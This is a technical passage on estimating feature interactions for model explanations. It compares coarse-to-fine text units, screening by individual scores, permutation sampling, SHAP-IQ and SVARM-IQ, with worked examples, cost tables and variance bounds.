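There are good reasons to accept this loss. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (2025) explains the predictions a language model makes from crash reports of about 500 tokens (words and word pieces). It uses segments between commas or full stops as features, partly to reduce computation and partly because masking scattered tokens can make a text ambiguous. Masking whole segments leaves something closer to normal writing.

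### Image patches and the limits of resolution

Images need grouping even more than text does. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pixel pairs, while the 6 by 8 grid that Kang and colleagues use has 1,128 pairs of cells. Doubling the grid's resolution in each direction gives 192 cells and 18,336 pairs.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, study how fine a grid a fixed budget can support. They treat the set of important features as a message sent over a noisy channel, and each evaluation as one use of that channel. If k of n features matter, and every set of k is equally likely, identifying the right set takes log2 C(n,k) bits. If the number of bits divided by the number of evaluations in the budget exceeds the most information one evaluation can carry, the probability of finding exactly the right set goes to zero as the problem grows, for any algorithm.

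The counting used for single features also applies to pairs. Finding 5 important pairs among 1,128 takes 44 bits, and finding 5 among 18,336 takes 64, a modest increase for 16 times as many pairs. But an object that covers one cell of the coarse grid covers four cells of the fine one, so each important pair can become 16. Finding the resulting 80 pairs among 18,336 takes about 740 bits.

The result is limited in practice because it concerns exact identification of the important set, and approximate scores may be good enough. Karakaya and Ercetin also fit a linear surrogate and treat whatever it misses as random noise, though much of what it misses comes from interactions. An explanation that includes pairs of features could partly capture these.

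### From coarse units to fine ones

Many words in a long document have little effect on the output, so a method can score large units first and split only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) does this for question answering over several documents. It first adds whole documents in random order and records which ones change the model's answer. It then repeats the procedure, adding the important documents word by word and the others as single blocks. The experiments also use a sentence level between documents and words.

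Suppose there are ten documents of 100 words each, and two of them are important. One random ordering of all the words takes 1,000 evaluations. With refinement, it takes 208, of which 200 are for the words in the two important documents and one is for each of the other eight documents.

With ten documents and 100 orderings, ordinary sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on one A100 graphics processor, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With only 10 orderings, TextGenSHAP cut the time for the larger of the two models from about two hours to five minutes. Part of the gain comes from speculative decoding, which reuses an answer the model gave under an earlier mask as a guess and checks it in one pass. This makes each evaluation faster but doesn't reduce the number of evaluations.

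Enouen and colleagues test the scores by using them to rank passages for retrieval. On the Natural Questions dataset, the area under the recall curve rose from 84.2 to 87.5 with 10 orderings and 88.5 with 100. On a second dataset, MIRACL, it fell from 80.2 to 77.3 even with 100 orderings. They attribute the drop to sparse labels. When they added machine-generated labels, the scores improved the ranking. These tests concern whole passages, so they don't measure how much accuracy the word scores lose through refinement.

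Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose a similar framework, MExGen, in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It scores sentences first, then splits the top few into phrases or words and scores these together with the remaining sentences. They split at most three sentences in the summarisation experiments and only one in question answering. One version, C-LIME, fits a linear model to 10 masked inputs per unit and masks at most three units at a time. For the 600-word document, C-LIME would use 400 evaluations on the 40 sentences, then 820 on the remaining 37 sentences and the 45 words from the split ones. Scoring all 600 words at the same rate would take 6,000 evaluations.

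Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default text method, which gives all tokens in a cluster the same score. They remove the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of the tokens, and measure how far the output moves from the original. A larger change indicates a better explanation. PartitionSHAP had at least as many evaluations as C-LIME.

| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | PartitionSHAP |
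|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBart | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBart | 13.5 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.4 |

C-LIME does better in every row, by a wide margin for DistilBart and a narrow one elsewhere. The two methods differ in both their units and how they compute scores, so the table does not isolate the effect of granularity. MExGen and TextGenSHAP also score units individually, so getting interactions from them would require computing an interaction index on the final mixed set of units.

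Evidence is mixed on which granularity people find useful. In a study of 88 machine learning practitioners by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 56% preferred multi-level explanations to sentence-level ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the segments themselves. Participants found the resulting explanations more useful than those from PartitionSHAP and MExGen, but perceived usefulness does not measure how well an explanation matches the model.

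*TokenShapley* (2025) reports that finer units help when tracing an answer back to its source passages. Its token-level method reached 82% accuracy with Llama-3 on 197 examples, while a baseline that compares sentence embeddings reached 70%. Here too, the methods differ in more than granularity. A cleaner experiment would vary only the units and hold the model, index and budget fixed.

The usual settings still use coarse features. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and splits only the top-ranked sentence into words. An interaction index computed on these features could not show an interaction between a word in that sentence and a particular word in another sentence.

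### Screening by individual scores

Coarse-to-fine refinement is a form of screening, which means looking for interactions only among units with large individual scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues screen single features by keeping those with the highest Shapley values or the highest scores from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. They then apply the exact Shapley-Taylor formula to that subset. Keeping 10 features out of 100 reduces the number of coalitions from 2^100 to 1,024.

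Dropped features still have to be either visible or masked, and the choice affects the result. In the four-feature game, dropping feature 1 changes the score of {2,3} from 5 to either 6 or 4, depending on that choice.

A more serious problem is that a feature can have a strong interaction but an individual score of zero. Let v(T) be a pure XOR, equal to 1 when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present and 0 otherwise. Adding feature 1 raises the output by 1 if feature 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 if feature 2 is present. The two effects cancel, and the same holds for feature 2, so both features have a Shapley value of 0 and screening drops them at any threshold, even though their interaction is −2.

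Other individual scores miss other effects. The next table compares three ways of scoring one feature of a pair. Leave-one-out is the change in output when we mask the feature and leave everything else visible. The mean squared change is the squared effect of adding the feature, averaged over all coalitions without it.

| Game on two features | Shapley value | Leave-one-out | Mean squared change | Interaction |
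|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Leave-one-out detects the XOR but misses the OR, which arises when two sentences state the same fact and either one is enough. C-LIME probably has the same weakness on long texts, because it masks at most three units at a time and so will rarely mask both sentences.

The mean squared change detects all three. It equals 4 · Σ F(S)² over all groups S that contain the feature, so it is zero only when the feature has no effect in any coalition. It can use the same sampled evaluations as the Shapley value. TextGenSHAP has a similar advantage because it counts every change in the generated answer, and changes in opposite directions do not cancel.

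Screening by Shapley value can also fail without an XOR. In the eleven-person example of Tsai and colleagues with p = 0.2, the output for the full team is 11 − 0.2 · 55 = 0. By symmetry, all eleven Shapley values are 0, so screening would drop everyone, but the faithful scores are 0.95 for each person and −0.191 for each pair. Diminishing returns of this kind seem more likely in a real model than an exact XOR.

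Little work has measured how often real models behave this way. The double negative in Kang and colleagues' review sentence is close to an XOR, but methods that score one word at a time still give both words positive scores, so screening could have kept them. Butler and colleagues find that large interactions in language models tend to come with sizeable effects among their subsets. Both findings suggest that screening seldom misses an interaction completely, but neither gives a miss rate.

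### A plan for 5,000 evaluations

Suppose the budget for the 600-word document is 5,000 evaluations. The simplest plan is to cut the text into 12 blocks of 50 words and evaluate all 4,096 coalitions. This gives exact interactions of every order between blocks, with no screening, but a 50-word block may be too coarse to explain much. The following plan finds interactions between individual words, again assuming 40 sentences of 15 words.

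| Step | New evaluations |
|---|---|
| Add the 40 sentences one by one in 30 random orders | 1,172 |
| Evaluate all coalitions of the top 10 sentences and one block holding the rest | 2,046 |
| Compute a derivative for every pair of words in three sentences | 1,035 |
| Mask random words in the 30 sentences of the block | 720 |
| Total | 4,973 |

The first step estimates each sentence's Shapley value and mean squared change. The ten sentences with the largest mean squared change go on to the second step. Thirty orders are enough to find sentences that often change the output, but a sentence that does so in only one order out of ten has about a 4% chance of showing no effect in any of the thirty.

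The second step merges the other 30 sentences into a single block, so there are 11 groups and 2,048 coalitions, two of which the first step already covered. This gives a complete table for the merged game, from which we can compute any of the indices exactly.

The third step takes the three sentences that interact most strongly, which contain 45 words and 990 word pairs. For each pair, we compute the derivative with everything else visible. This takes one evaluation per word and one per pair, plus one for the full document. Doing the same for all 600 words would take about 180,000 evaluations, or five hours at 100 milliseconds each, while the whole plan takes about eight minutes. Unlike the indices, which are averages, these derivatives describe a single coalition. They would miss a fact that the document states three times, for example, because masking any two statements leaves the third.

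In the last step, we look for effects that cancel within a sentence. For each of the 30 sentences in the block, we mask a random half of its words 24 times, leaving the rest of the document visible. If the output changes a lot under these partial masks but changed little when the whole sentence was added or removed, the sentence contains words with opposing effects and needs its own word-level analysis.

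## How can one model evaluation update every interaction score?

To get an interaction index from the word-pair derivatives in that plan, we would have to compute each pair's derivative in many more coalitions. With 100 features, sampling 50 derivatives for each of the 4,950 pairs takes 990,000 evaluations. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ instead use each evaluation to update the scores of all groups at once. We first describe the older method, permutation sampling, to show what this saves.

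### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order and adds them to the empty coalition one at a time. This is efficient for single features, because n + 1 model evaluations give the effect of adding each of the n features to those before it. Averaging these effects over many orderings estimates each feature's Shapley value.

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a random procedure for the Shapley interaction index that merges S into one player before shuffling. An ordinary ordering of the n features corresponds to a merged one only if the members of S are adjacent, and T is then the set of features before them. In the four-feature game, the ordering 4, 2, 3, 1 has the adjacent pairs {2,4}, {2,3} and {1,3}, so we can compute, for example, that the derivative of {2,3} at T = {4} is 4. The ordering gives no usable derivative for the other pairs, {1,2}, {1,4} and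 {3,4}.

An ordering contains n − k + 1 runs of k neighbouring features, while there are C(n,k) groups. With 14 features, a given pair is adjacent in one ordering out of 7, a triple in one out of 30, and a group of four in one out of 91. The estimate for S is the average derivative over the orderings in which its members were adjacent. (A formula in the main text of *SHAP-IQ* averages over all orderings, which would make the scores too small, but the pseudocode divides by the right count.)

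The Shapley-Taylor index has no such restriction. For a group S of the top order k, T is the set of features that come before all members of S, wherever those members stand. Every group of size k therefore gets a derivative from every ordering. In the ordering 4, 2, 3, 1, the derivative is 4 for the pair {2,3}, 2 for {1,3} and 0 for the other pairs. Together with the score of 1 for feature 1, these add up to 7, as efficiency requires. But each derivative takes 2^k evaluations, and each ordering now requires C(n,k) derivatives.

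The table gives the cost of one ordering of 14 features, as Fumagalli and colleagues count it.

| Group size | Shapley interaction: groups updated | Evaluations | Shapley-Taylor: groups updated | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 of 91 | 52 | 91 of 91 | 364 |
| 3 | 12 of 364 | 96 | 364 of 364 | 2,912 |
| 4 | 11 of 1,001 | 176 | 1,001 of 1,001 | 16,016 |

Each ordering takes so many evaluations that even 16,384, which would cover every coalition of 14 features, allow only five orderings when we estimate Shapley-Taylor scores for triples. For Shapley interactions of all sizes up to four, the same number allows 46 orderings, and about 60% of the groups of four never receive an update.

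Permutation sampling needs fewer evaluations than this count implies, because many of the coalitions in one ordering are identical. A program that stores the model's outputs needs 96 evaluations per ordering instead of 352 to handle all group sizes up to four for the Shapley interaction index, and 106 instead of 364 for Shapley-Taylor pairs. The pseudocode in *SHAP-IQ* counts all the evaluations for every derivative, including repeats. If the experiments followed it, they overstated the evaluations permutation sampling needs by a factor of three to four in these settings. Even with stored outputs, each group of four would get fewer than two derivatives on average from the full budget.

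### One sum over all coalitions

Sampling derivatives is wasteful because each derivative applies to only one group S. An evaluation v(T) isn't tied to a particular group, so we can rewrite the index so that v(T) appears on its own.

Recall that each coalition T appears exactly once when we write out all the derivatives in I(S). Its part inside S, T ∩ S, fixes the sign in front of v(T), and the size of its part outside S, |T| − |T ∩ S|, fixes the weight, so

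I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N} v(T) · g(|T|, |T ∩ S|), with g(t, m) = (−1)^(|S|−m) · w(t − m).

For a given index and group size, the factor g depends only on the size of T and how many members of S it contains. If v is constant, every derivative is zero, so the factors must add up to zero over all coalitions. We can therefore replace v(T) with v(T) − v(∅) without changing the score. Fumagalli and colleagues build SHAP-IQ on this representation.

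Subtracting v(∅) does not change an exact sum, because the factors cancel. In a random sample of coalitions they do not cancel exactly, so a large v(∅) would add noise to every score.

For a pair in a game with four features, the Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for outside parts of size 0, 1 and 2. These weights give the following factors.

| Members of S in T | No other feature in T | One other | Two others |
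|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| One | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Now let S = {2,3}. The coalitions that contain both features have outputs 4, 7, 4 and 7, and they contribute 4/3 + 7/6 + 4/6 + 7/3 = 5.5. Four of the coalitions that contain only one of the two also include feature 1, so they have an output of 1, and they contribute −1/6 − 1/6 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1. Of those that contain neither, {1} and {1,4} contribute 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. The total is 5, the same as the weighted average of the four derivatives.

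For single features, the formula simplifies to

I({i}) = [v(N) − v(∅)] / n + Σ [v(T) − v(∅)] · μ(|T|) · (1 − |T|/n if i is in T, −|T|/n if not),

where the sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and μ(t) = 1 / ((n−1) · C(n−2, t−1)). Each feature starts with an equal share of the total. A coalition with a high output then raises the scores of its members and lowers the others by the same amount in total. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, for single features and with a suitable sampling rule, SHAP-IQ gives the same estimates as Unbiased KernelSHAP, an earlier method that needed matrix algebra to compute them.

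### One sampling step

To estimate the sum, we draw coalitions at random with known probabilities p(T) and average the quantity

[v(T) − v(∅)] · g(|T|, |T ∩ S|) / p(T).

Dividing by p(T) compensates for drawing some coalitions more often than others, which makes the estimate unbiased. Only the factor g depends on S, so one evaluation of v(T) updates the estimate for every pair, triple and single feature. This is called maximum sample reuse. Thies and colleagues trace it to Wang and Jia's work on the Banzhaf value, which SHAP-IQ extended to interactions.

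In the four-feature game, suppose we have already evaluated all coalitions of size 0, 1, 3 and 4. They contribute exactly 11/3 to the score of {2,3}, and the six coalitions of size 2 have to supply the remaining 4/3. We draw one of the six at random, so p(T) = 1/6. If the draw is {2,3}, the output is 4 and the updates are:

- for {2,3}, with both members present, 4 · (1/3) · 6 = 8;
- for {1,4}, with neither present, also 4 · (1/3) · 6 = 8;
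- for each of the other four pairs, with one member present, 4 · (−1/6) · 6 = −4.

After this draw, the estimate for {2,3} is 11/3 + 8, or about 11.7, far from the true 5. A draw of {1,4} adds 2, which is also slightly too much. The other four draws leave the estimate too low, since {1,2} and {1,3} each subtract 1, and {2,4} and {3,4} add nothing. The average of the six updates is 8/6 = 4/3, which is the difference between 11/3 and 5.

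The six updates from the draw {2,3} also sum to zero, since 8 + 8 − 4 · 4 = 0. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this always happens for the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices when the coalition has at least k and at most n − k features. Sampling then changes the scores of individual groups of size k but not their sum, so Shapley-Taylor estimates satisfy efficiency after any number of draws. The faithful Shapley index lacks this property.

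For the Banzhaf index, the natural choice is to draw all coalitions with equal probability. Each update is then the output times g/p, which is ±2^|S|. Since the Banzhaf interaction is (−2)^|S| · F(S), this is equivalent to estimating each Fourier coefficient F(S) by a signed average of the sampled outputs.

SHAP-IQ computes a running mean and variance for each group in one pass through the samples. Users can estimate each score's uncertainty from the variance. They can also update only chosen groups, such as the pairs that remain after screening.

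For the faithful Shapley index, Fumagalli and colleagues apply SHAP-IQ only to groups of the top order, because they had no formula in terms of derivatives for smaller groups. The formula based on Möbius coefficients also gives factors that depend only on |T| and |T ∩ S|, so it seems SHAP-IQ could be extended to smaller groups.

### Evaluating the smallest and largest coalitions in full

There are few very small and very large coalitions, but each carries a lot of Shapley weight. Random sampling would draw some of them repeatedly and might still miss others. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ therefore evaluate all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes and sample only from the sizes in between.

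SHAP-IQ sets the cut-off based on the budget of model evaluations. In the experiments, it draws a size t with probability proportional to 1 / (t(n − t)), and then a random coalition of that size. To find the cut-off, it starts with the smallest and largest coalition sizes and works inwards. If the expected number of draws for each coalition of a given size is at least one, it evaluates all of them, subtracts the number of evaluations from the budget, and repeats the test for the next size.

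With 14 features and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the method uses 30 on the empty and full coalitions and those of size 1 and 13. With the remaining 970, it would draw coalitions of size 2 about 135 times, but only 91 exist, so it evaluates them all, together with the 91 of size 12. With the 788 evaluations then left, it would draw coalitions of size 3 about 110 times, fewer than the 364 that exist, so it starts sampling at that size. In total, it uses 212 evaluations on the small and large coalitions that it evaluates exhaustively. SVARM-IQ applies a similar test but gives all sizes the same probability. With the same budget, the expected number of draws of size 2 would be 88, fewer than the 91 needed, so SVARM-IQ would start sampling at size 2.

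Fumagalli and colleagues found that the exact part works surprisingly well without the sampled part. When they used the scores to compute n-Shapley values, which adjust Shapley interactions so that they satisfy efficiency, the version without sampling came closer to the exact values than full SHAP-IQ.

The small game suggests why. The exact part gives 11/3 for {2,3}, an error of 4/3. Adding the average of a few random draws removes this bias but introduces noise. We need six draws to bring the typical (root mean squared) error below 4/3, and six evaluations could have covered all six coalitions of size 2. However, leaving out the middle sizes biases the estimate, and more draws can't correct that bias.

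### SVARM-IQ and its strata

SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by sorting the sampled coalitions into groups called strata and averaging within each. For a given group S of k features, a stratum contains all coalitions that include the same members of S and the same number of other features. S has 2^k subsets, and the number of other features ranges from 0 to n − k, so there are 2^k · (n − k + 1) strata for S.

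The strata of {2,3} in the four-feature game have these average outputs:

| Other features present | Both 2 and 3 | Only 2 | Only 3 | Neither | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The last column is the first average minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth, following the signs of the derivative. Each entry is the average derivative of {2,3} over all coalitions with ℓ other features. The index is a weighted average of this column, where the weight for ℓ other features is C(n−k, ℓ) · w(ℓ). Under the Shapley interaction index, this weight is the same for every ℓ, so the score is (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5.

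Since the strata don't depend on the index, the same averages give all four:

| Index | Weights for 0, 1 and 2 other features | Score of {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5 |
| Shapley-Taylor (k = 2) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 14/3 |
| Faithful Shapley (k = 2) | 3/10, 2/5, 3/10 | 5 |

The algorithm of Kolpaczki and colleagues fills the strata as follows.

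1. Evaluate all coalitions at the two ends and compute their strata exactly.
2. Draw a size from those that remain, then a random coalition T of that size, and evaluate v(T).
3. For every group S, find the one stratum to which T belongs. T ∩ S gives the members present, and |T| − |T ∩ S| gives the number of other features.
4. Update the running mean and the count of that stratum, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
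5. For every S, combine the stratum means with the signs of the derivative and the weights of the index.

All coalitions in a stratum have the same size, and step 2 draws them with equal probability. The running mean is therefore an ordinary sample average, and there is no need to divide by p(T).

Suppose again that we know all outputs except those for coalitions of size 2, and that both methods use the sample {2,3}, {1,4}, {1,2} and {1,3}. SHAP-IQ averages the updates 8, 2, −1 and −1 to get 2, and estimates 11/3 + 2, or 5.67. In SVARM-IQ, {2,3} and {1,4} are the only coalitions in their strata, so one draw of each gives the exact stratum mean. The stratum for "only 2 and one other feature" contains {1,2} and {2,4}, and the draw of {1,2} sets its mean to 1 instead of 0.5. The same happens with feature 3. As a result, the middle entry in the last column becomes 4 instead of 5, and the estimate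 is (4 + 4 + 6)/3, or 4.67.

If the next draw is {2,3} again, SHAP-IQ's estimate jumps to 6.87, while SVARM-IQ's stays at 4.67 because averaging two identical outputs doesn't change the mean. SHAP-IQ's estimate depends on how often each kind of coalition happens to be drawn. SVARM-IQ removes that source of variation by dividing by the actual count in each stratum, which leaves only the variation within strata.

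The variation within a stratum is often smaller than the variation among all coalitions. A model's output tends to depend on how much of the input is visible, and the coalitions in a stratum all have the same size and contain the same members of S. If v depends only on the size of the coalition, one draw per stratum gives every score exactly. Kolpaczki and colleagues suggest that this smaller variation is probably why their estimates improve so quickly at small budgets.

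A stratum that is never sampled keeps its starting value of zero, which biases the score. For their theoretical results, Kolpaczki and colleagues add a warm-up that uses one evaluation for each stratum not already computed exactly. This can take 4,004 evaluations for pairs among 14 features and 1.9 million for pairs among 100 features. The basic algorithm omits the warm-up, so the proof that the estimates are unbiased doesn't apply to it at small budgets. The strata that take longest to fill are those where a small coalition contains all of S. With 14 features, a random coalition of size 3 contains a given pair only 3% of the time.

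Permutation sampling still has one advantage over SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. If two features don't interact, their derivative is zero in every coalition, so a single ordering gives the right answer. SHAP-IQ multiplies whole outputs by positive and negative factors, and SVARM-IQ subtracts averages that come from different samples, so effects unrelated to the pair cancel only as the number of samples grows. Thies and colleagues call SHAP-IQ fast but inaccurate for the related reason that its variance grows with the square of the outputs and, in their tests, increases at higher orders.

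### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on three kinds of value function:

- DistilBERT, a small language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, on 50 reviews with 14 features each;
- ResNet18, an image classifier, on 50 images divided into 14 regions;
- 50 synthetic games with 30 features, each a sum of 50 random AND terms.

The largest budget was 16,384 evaluations. This equals the number of coalitions for the two real models, whose true scores came from the complete table. The true scores for the synthetic games came from the known AND terms. The measures were mean squared error and precision at ten, the share of the ten largest interactions that the method identifies.

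SHAP-IQ outperformed permutation sampling on the Shapley interaction index for both real models. On the language model, it also outperformed permutation sampling on the Shapley-Taylor index, but a regression method outperformed it on the faithful Shapley index. In the synthetic games, SHAP-IQ outperformed every baseline, including the regression. One likely reason is that the AND terms in these games could contain any number of features, so many were large, and the regression approximated them using only single features and pairs.

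Kolpaczki and colleagues ran SVARM-IQ on the language model DistilBERT and on ResNet18, again with 14 features, and on a vision transformer, an image model, with the image cut into 9 or 16 patches. They also used synthetic games with 20 features. They compared SVARM-IQ with SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling, but used regression instead of permutation sampling for the faithful index. SVARM-IQ was the most accurate for Shapley interactions of pairs and triples on DistilBERT and the vision transformer. On ResNet18 it also beat both baselines for the Shapley-Taylor index, but regression again had lower errors for the faithful index.

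Both papers plot their errors as curves without giving figures in the text, so the results establish a ranking but not the size of the differences. The DistilBERT curves are not directly comparable between the papers because Fumagalli and colleagues masked the absent words, while Kolpaczki and colleagues deleted them and shortened the sentence, which gives a different v.

In one example, the vision transformer correctly classified a photograph of two Labradors, which was divided into 16 patches. Computing the exact scores takes 65,536 evaluations. SVARM-IQ used 5,000, or 7.6% as many, and its scores for patches and pairs looked almost the same as the exact ones, while those from permutation sampling were visibly off. Patches that showed different parts of a face, such as an eye and a mouth, had positive interactions, while patches that each showed an eye had negative ones, because a second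 eye adds less once one is visible.

The gap is plausible given how much data each method gets from 5,000 evaluations. By the evaluation counts in *SHAP-IQ*'s pseudocode, they cover 54 orderings when we score single patches and pairs, which gives each pair about 7 derivatives. SVARM-IQ uses all 5,000 outputs for every pair, assigning each output to one of the pair's 60 strata, so each stratum gets about 83 outputs on average.

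In all tests on real models, n was at most 16, and the evidence for larger inputs comes only from the synthetic games.

### Memory and time per update

Maximum sample reuse reduces the number of evaluations but not the number of scores. SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ both update all C(n,k) groups after each evaluation. SHAP-IQ stores a few numbers per group, while SVARM-IQ stores a mean and a count for each of 2^k · C(n,k) · (n − k + 1) strata. The table assumes 8 bytes per number.

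| n | Order k | Updates per evaluation | Strata in SVARM-IQ | Memory for the strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 91 | 4,732 | 76 kilobytes |
| 14 | 3 | 364 | 34,944 | 559 kilobytes |
| 100 | 2 | 4,950 | 1,960,200 | 31 megabytes |
| 100 | 3 | 161,700 | 126,772,800 | 2 gigabytes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 499,500 | 2.0 × 10^9 | 32 gigabytes |
| 1,000 | 3 | 166,167,000 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 21 terabytes |

Kolpaczki and colleagues call this growth the main limitation of SVARM-IQ and suggest merging neighbouring sizes into coarser strata, or tracking fewer groups. Coarser strata would save memory but reduce noise less, because they would mix coalitions of different sizes.

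The updates take negligible time when there are few interactions to score. Fumagalli and colleagues found that SHAP-IQ added little to the model's running time on a 16-word review. If one update takes 10 nanoseconds, updating the scores of all 4,950 pairs among 100 features adds 0.05 milliseconds to a model evaluation that takes 100 milliseconds. Updating the scores of all triples among 1,000 features would take 1.7 seconds per evaluation, 17 times as long as running the model.

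## How large is the sampling error, and how does it grow with order?

Exact scores are rarely available for large inputs, so the error of SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ must be inferred from theory or from the samples.

### The guarantee for SHAP-IQ

SHAP-IQ's estimate of a score is an exact part plus the average of B random updates, where B here counts only the random draws. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average over many runs, and consistent, so it approaches the true score as B grows. They also bound the chance of a large error. For any ε > 0,

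P(|estimate − I(S)| > ε) ≤ σ² / (B · ε²),

where σ² is the variance of a single update.

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability q that the error exceeds ε. The average of B independent draws has variance σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of one draw. The estimate is unbiased, so this is also its mean squared error. Errors larger than ε contribute at least qε² to the mean squared error, so q is at most σ²/(Bε²).

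In the four-feature game, with every size except 2 evaluated exactly, the six possible updates for {2,3} are 8, 2, −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their variance is 9.9. To keep the chance of an error above 1 at or below 5%, the bound requires 198 draws. Nobody would sample a game with 16 coalitions this way, but it shows what σ² contains:

σ² = Σ_T [v(T) − v(∅)]² · g² / p(T) − (mean update)².

The sum runs over the sampled coalitions and contains squared outputs, not squared derivatives. Features 1 and 4 don't interact, but their six updates are the same as those for {2,3}, so their variance is also 9.9.

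Without the subtraction of v(∅), adding 10 to every output would raise the variance for {2,3} from 9.9 to 283.

### A confidence interval for each score

Along with each score, SHAP-IQ returns s², the variance of the updates in the sample. Fumagalli and colleagues leave confidence bounds to future work, but the standard interval is easy to derive. The average of many independent updates is approximately normal, so

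estimate ± 1.96 · s / √B

contains the true score about 95% of the time. With s² = 9.9 and 400 draws, the interval is ±0.31. Chebyshev's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and gives ±0.70. For the same width, it needs about five times as many draws.

Thies and colleagues point out that drawing coalitions without replacement can only reduce the variance. The interval above is then wider than necessary.

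The interval can be too narrow if the sample misses a rare coalition with a large update. Suppose five draws hit each coalition of size 2 except {2,3}. The estimate is then 3.67, with an interval from 2.6 to 4.7, but the true score is 5. More draws soon fix this in a small game, but with many features, the rare coalitions are much rarer and their updates much larger.

### What stratification changes

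For SVARM-IQ's estimate of the score of a group S of k features, Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that

mean squared error ≤ (γ / B′) · Σ [C(n−k, ℓ) · w(ℓ)]² · σ²(stratum).

The sum runs over the sampled strata of S, and ℓ is the number of other features present. The factor γ is 2(n−1)² for pairs and n^(k−1) · (n−k+1)² for larger groups. Under the Shapley interaction index, the term in square brackets is always 1/(n−k+1), which leaves

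- for pairs, (2 / B′) times the sum of the stratum variances;
- for larger groups, (n^(k−1) / B′) times that sum.

Dividing either bound by ε² gives a bound on the chance that the error reaches ε, again by Chebyshev's inequality.

The proof assumes at least four features and includes the warm-up, so no stratum is empty. B′, the budget left after the exact evaluations and the warm-up, must be positive. The proof also fixes the probability of drawing each coalition size. It uses a distribution designed for pairs, and equal probabilities for larger groups.

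Compared with SHAP-IQ, the squared outputs have disappeared, and only the variation within strata remains. For {2,3} in the four-feature game, two of the sampled strata have a variance of 1/4 and the others have none. The bound is therefore 1/B′, while SHAP-IQ's mean squared error is 9.9/B. (This compares only the formulas, since the warm-up alone would take 24 evaluations.)

A more realistic case has 14 features, with only the sizes 0, 1, 13 and 14 computed exactly, which leaves 44 strata to sample for a pair. If the outputs in each stratum have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 0.88/B′. With 1,000 evaluations left after the warm-up, the typical error is at most 0.03, and the chance of an error of 0.1 or more is at most 9%.

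In practice, the stratum variances are unknown, but if all outputs lie between 0 and 1, no variance can exceed 1/4. The bound for pairs then becomes roughly 2n/B′. For triples, the same reasoning gives about 2n³/B′. Kolpaczki and colleagues expect that a separate analysis of triples would give a sharper bound, as it did for pairs.

### How the variance grows with order

Thies and colleagues study SHAP-IQ's kind of estimator under size-uniform sampling, which draws a size from 0 to n with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. If no output is larger than M in absolute value, the variance of a Shapley interaction score is at most M² · Γ / B, where

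Γ = Σ_T w(|T| − |T ∩ S|)² / p(T).

They prove that Γ grows in proportion to log(n) for single features and to n^(k−1) for groups of k ≥ 2 features. The variance bounds therefore grow as log(n)/B and n^(k−1)/B.

The cause is the importance weight w/p, which is a coalition's weight in the index divided by its probability of being drawn. The coalition that contains only the features of S has no outside features, so the index gives it the large weight 1/(n−k+1). But it is one of C(n,k) coalitions of size k, and the sampler draws it with probability only 1/((n+1) · C(n,k)). Its importance weight is therefore about C(n,k), which grows as n^k.

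The draw is rare, but the variance depends on the square of the weight. The squared weight times the probability is about C(n,k)/n, which grows as n^(k−1). The coalition of all features except S contributes the same amount. For single features, C(n,1)/n is only 1, and the logarithm comes from adding small contributions from coalitions of all sizes.

The bound is tight for the plain estimator. If v(T) = 1 for every coalition, all interactions are 0, but the variance of each estimate is exactly Γ/B. SHAP-IQ would estimate these interactions exactly because it subtracts v(∅). But changing only v(∅) to 0 restores almost all of the variance, so the subtraction does not solve the problem in general.

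For Banzhaf interactions, size-uniform sampling gives a variance bound that grows as 4^k · √n / B, and the constant game again attains it. The √n factor comes from drawing coalition sizes uniformly. If all coalitions are instead equally likely, which suits the Banzhaf index, Γ is exactly 4^k for any number of features.

The table gives exact values of Γ. The SHAP-IQ column uses the sampling probabilities from the SHAP-IQ experiments. These probabilities favour small and large coalitions, and the empty and full coalitions are evaluated exactly.

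| n | Group | n^(k−1) | Shapley, size-uniform | Shapley, SHAP-IQ's sampling | Banzhaf, size-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Pair | 30 | 79 | 63 | 51 |
| 30 | Triple | 900 | 719 | 588 | 204 |
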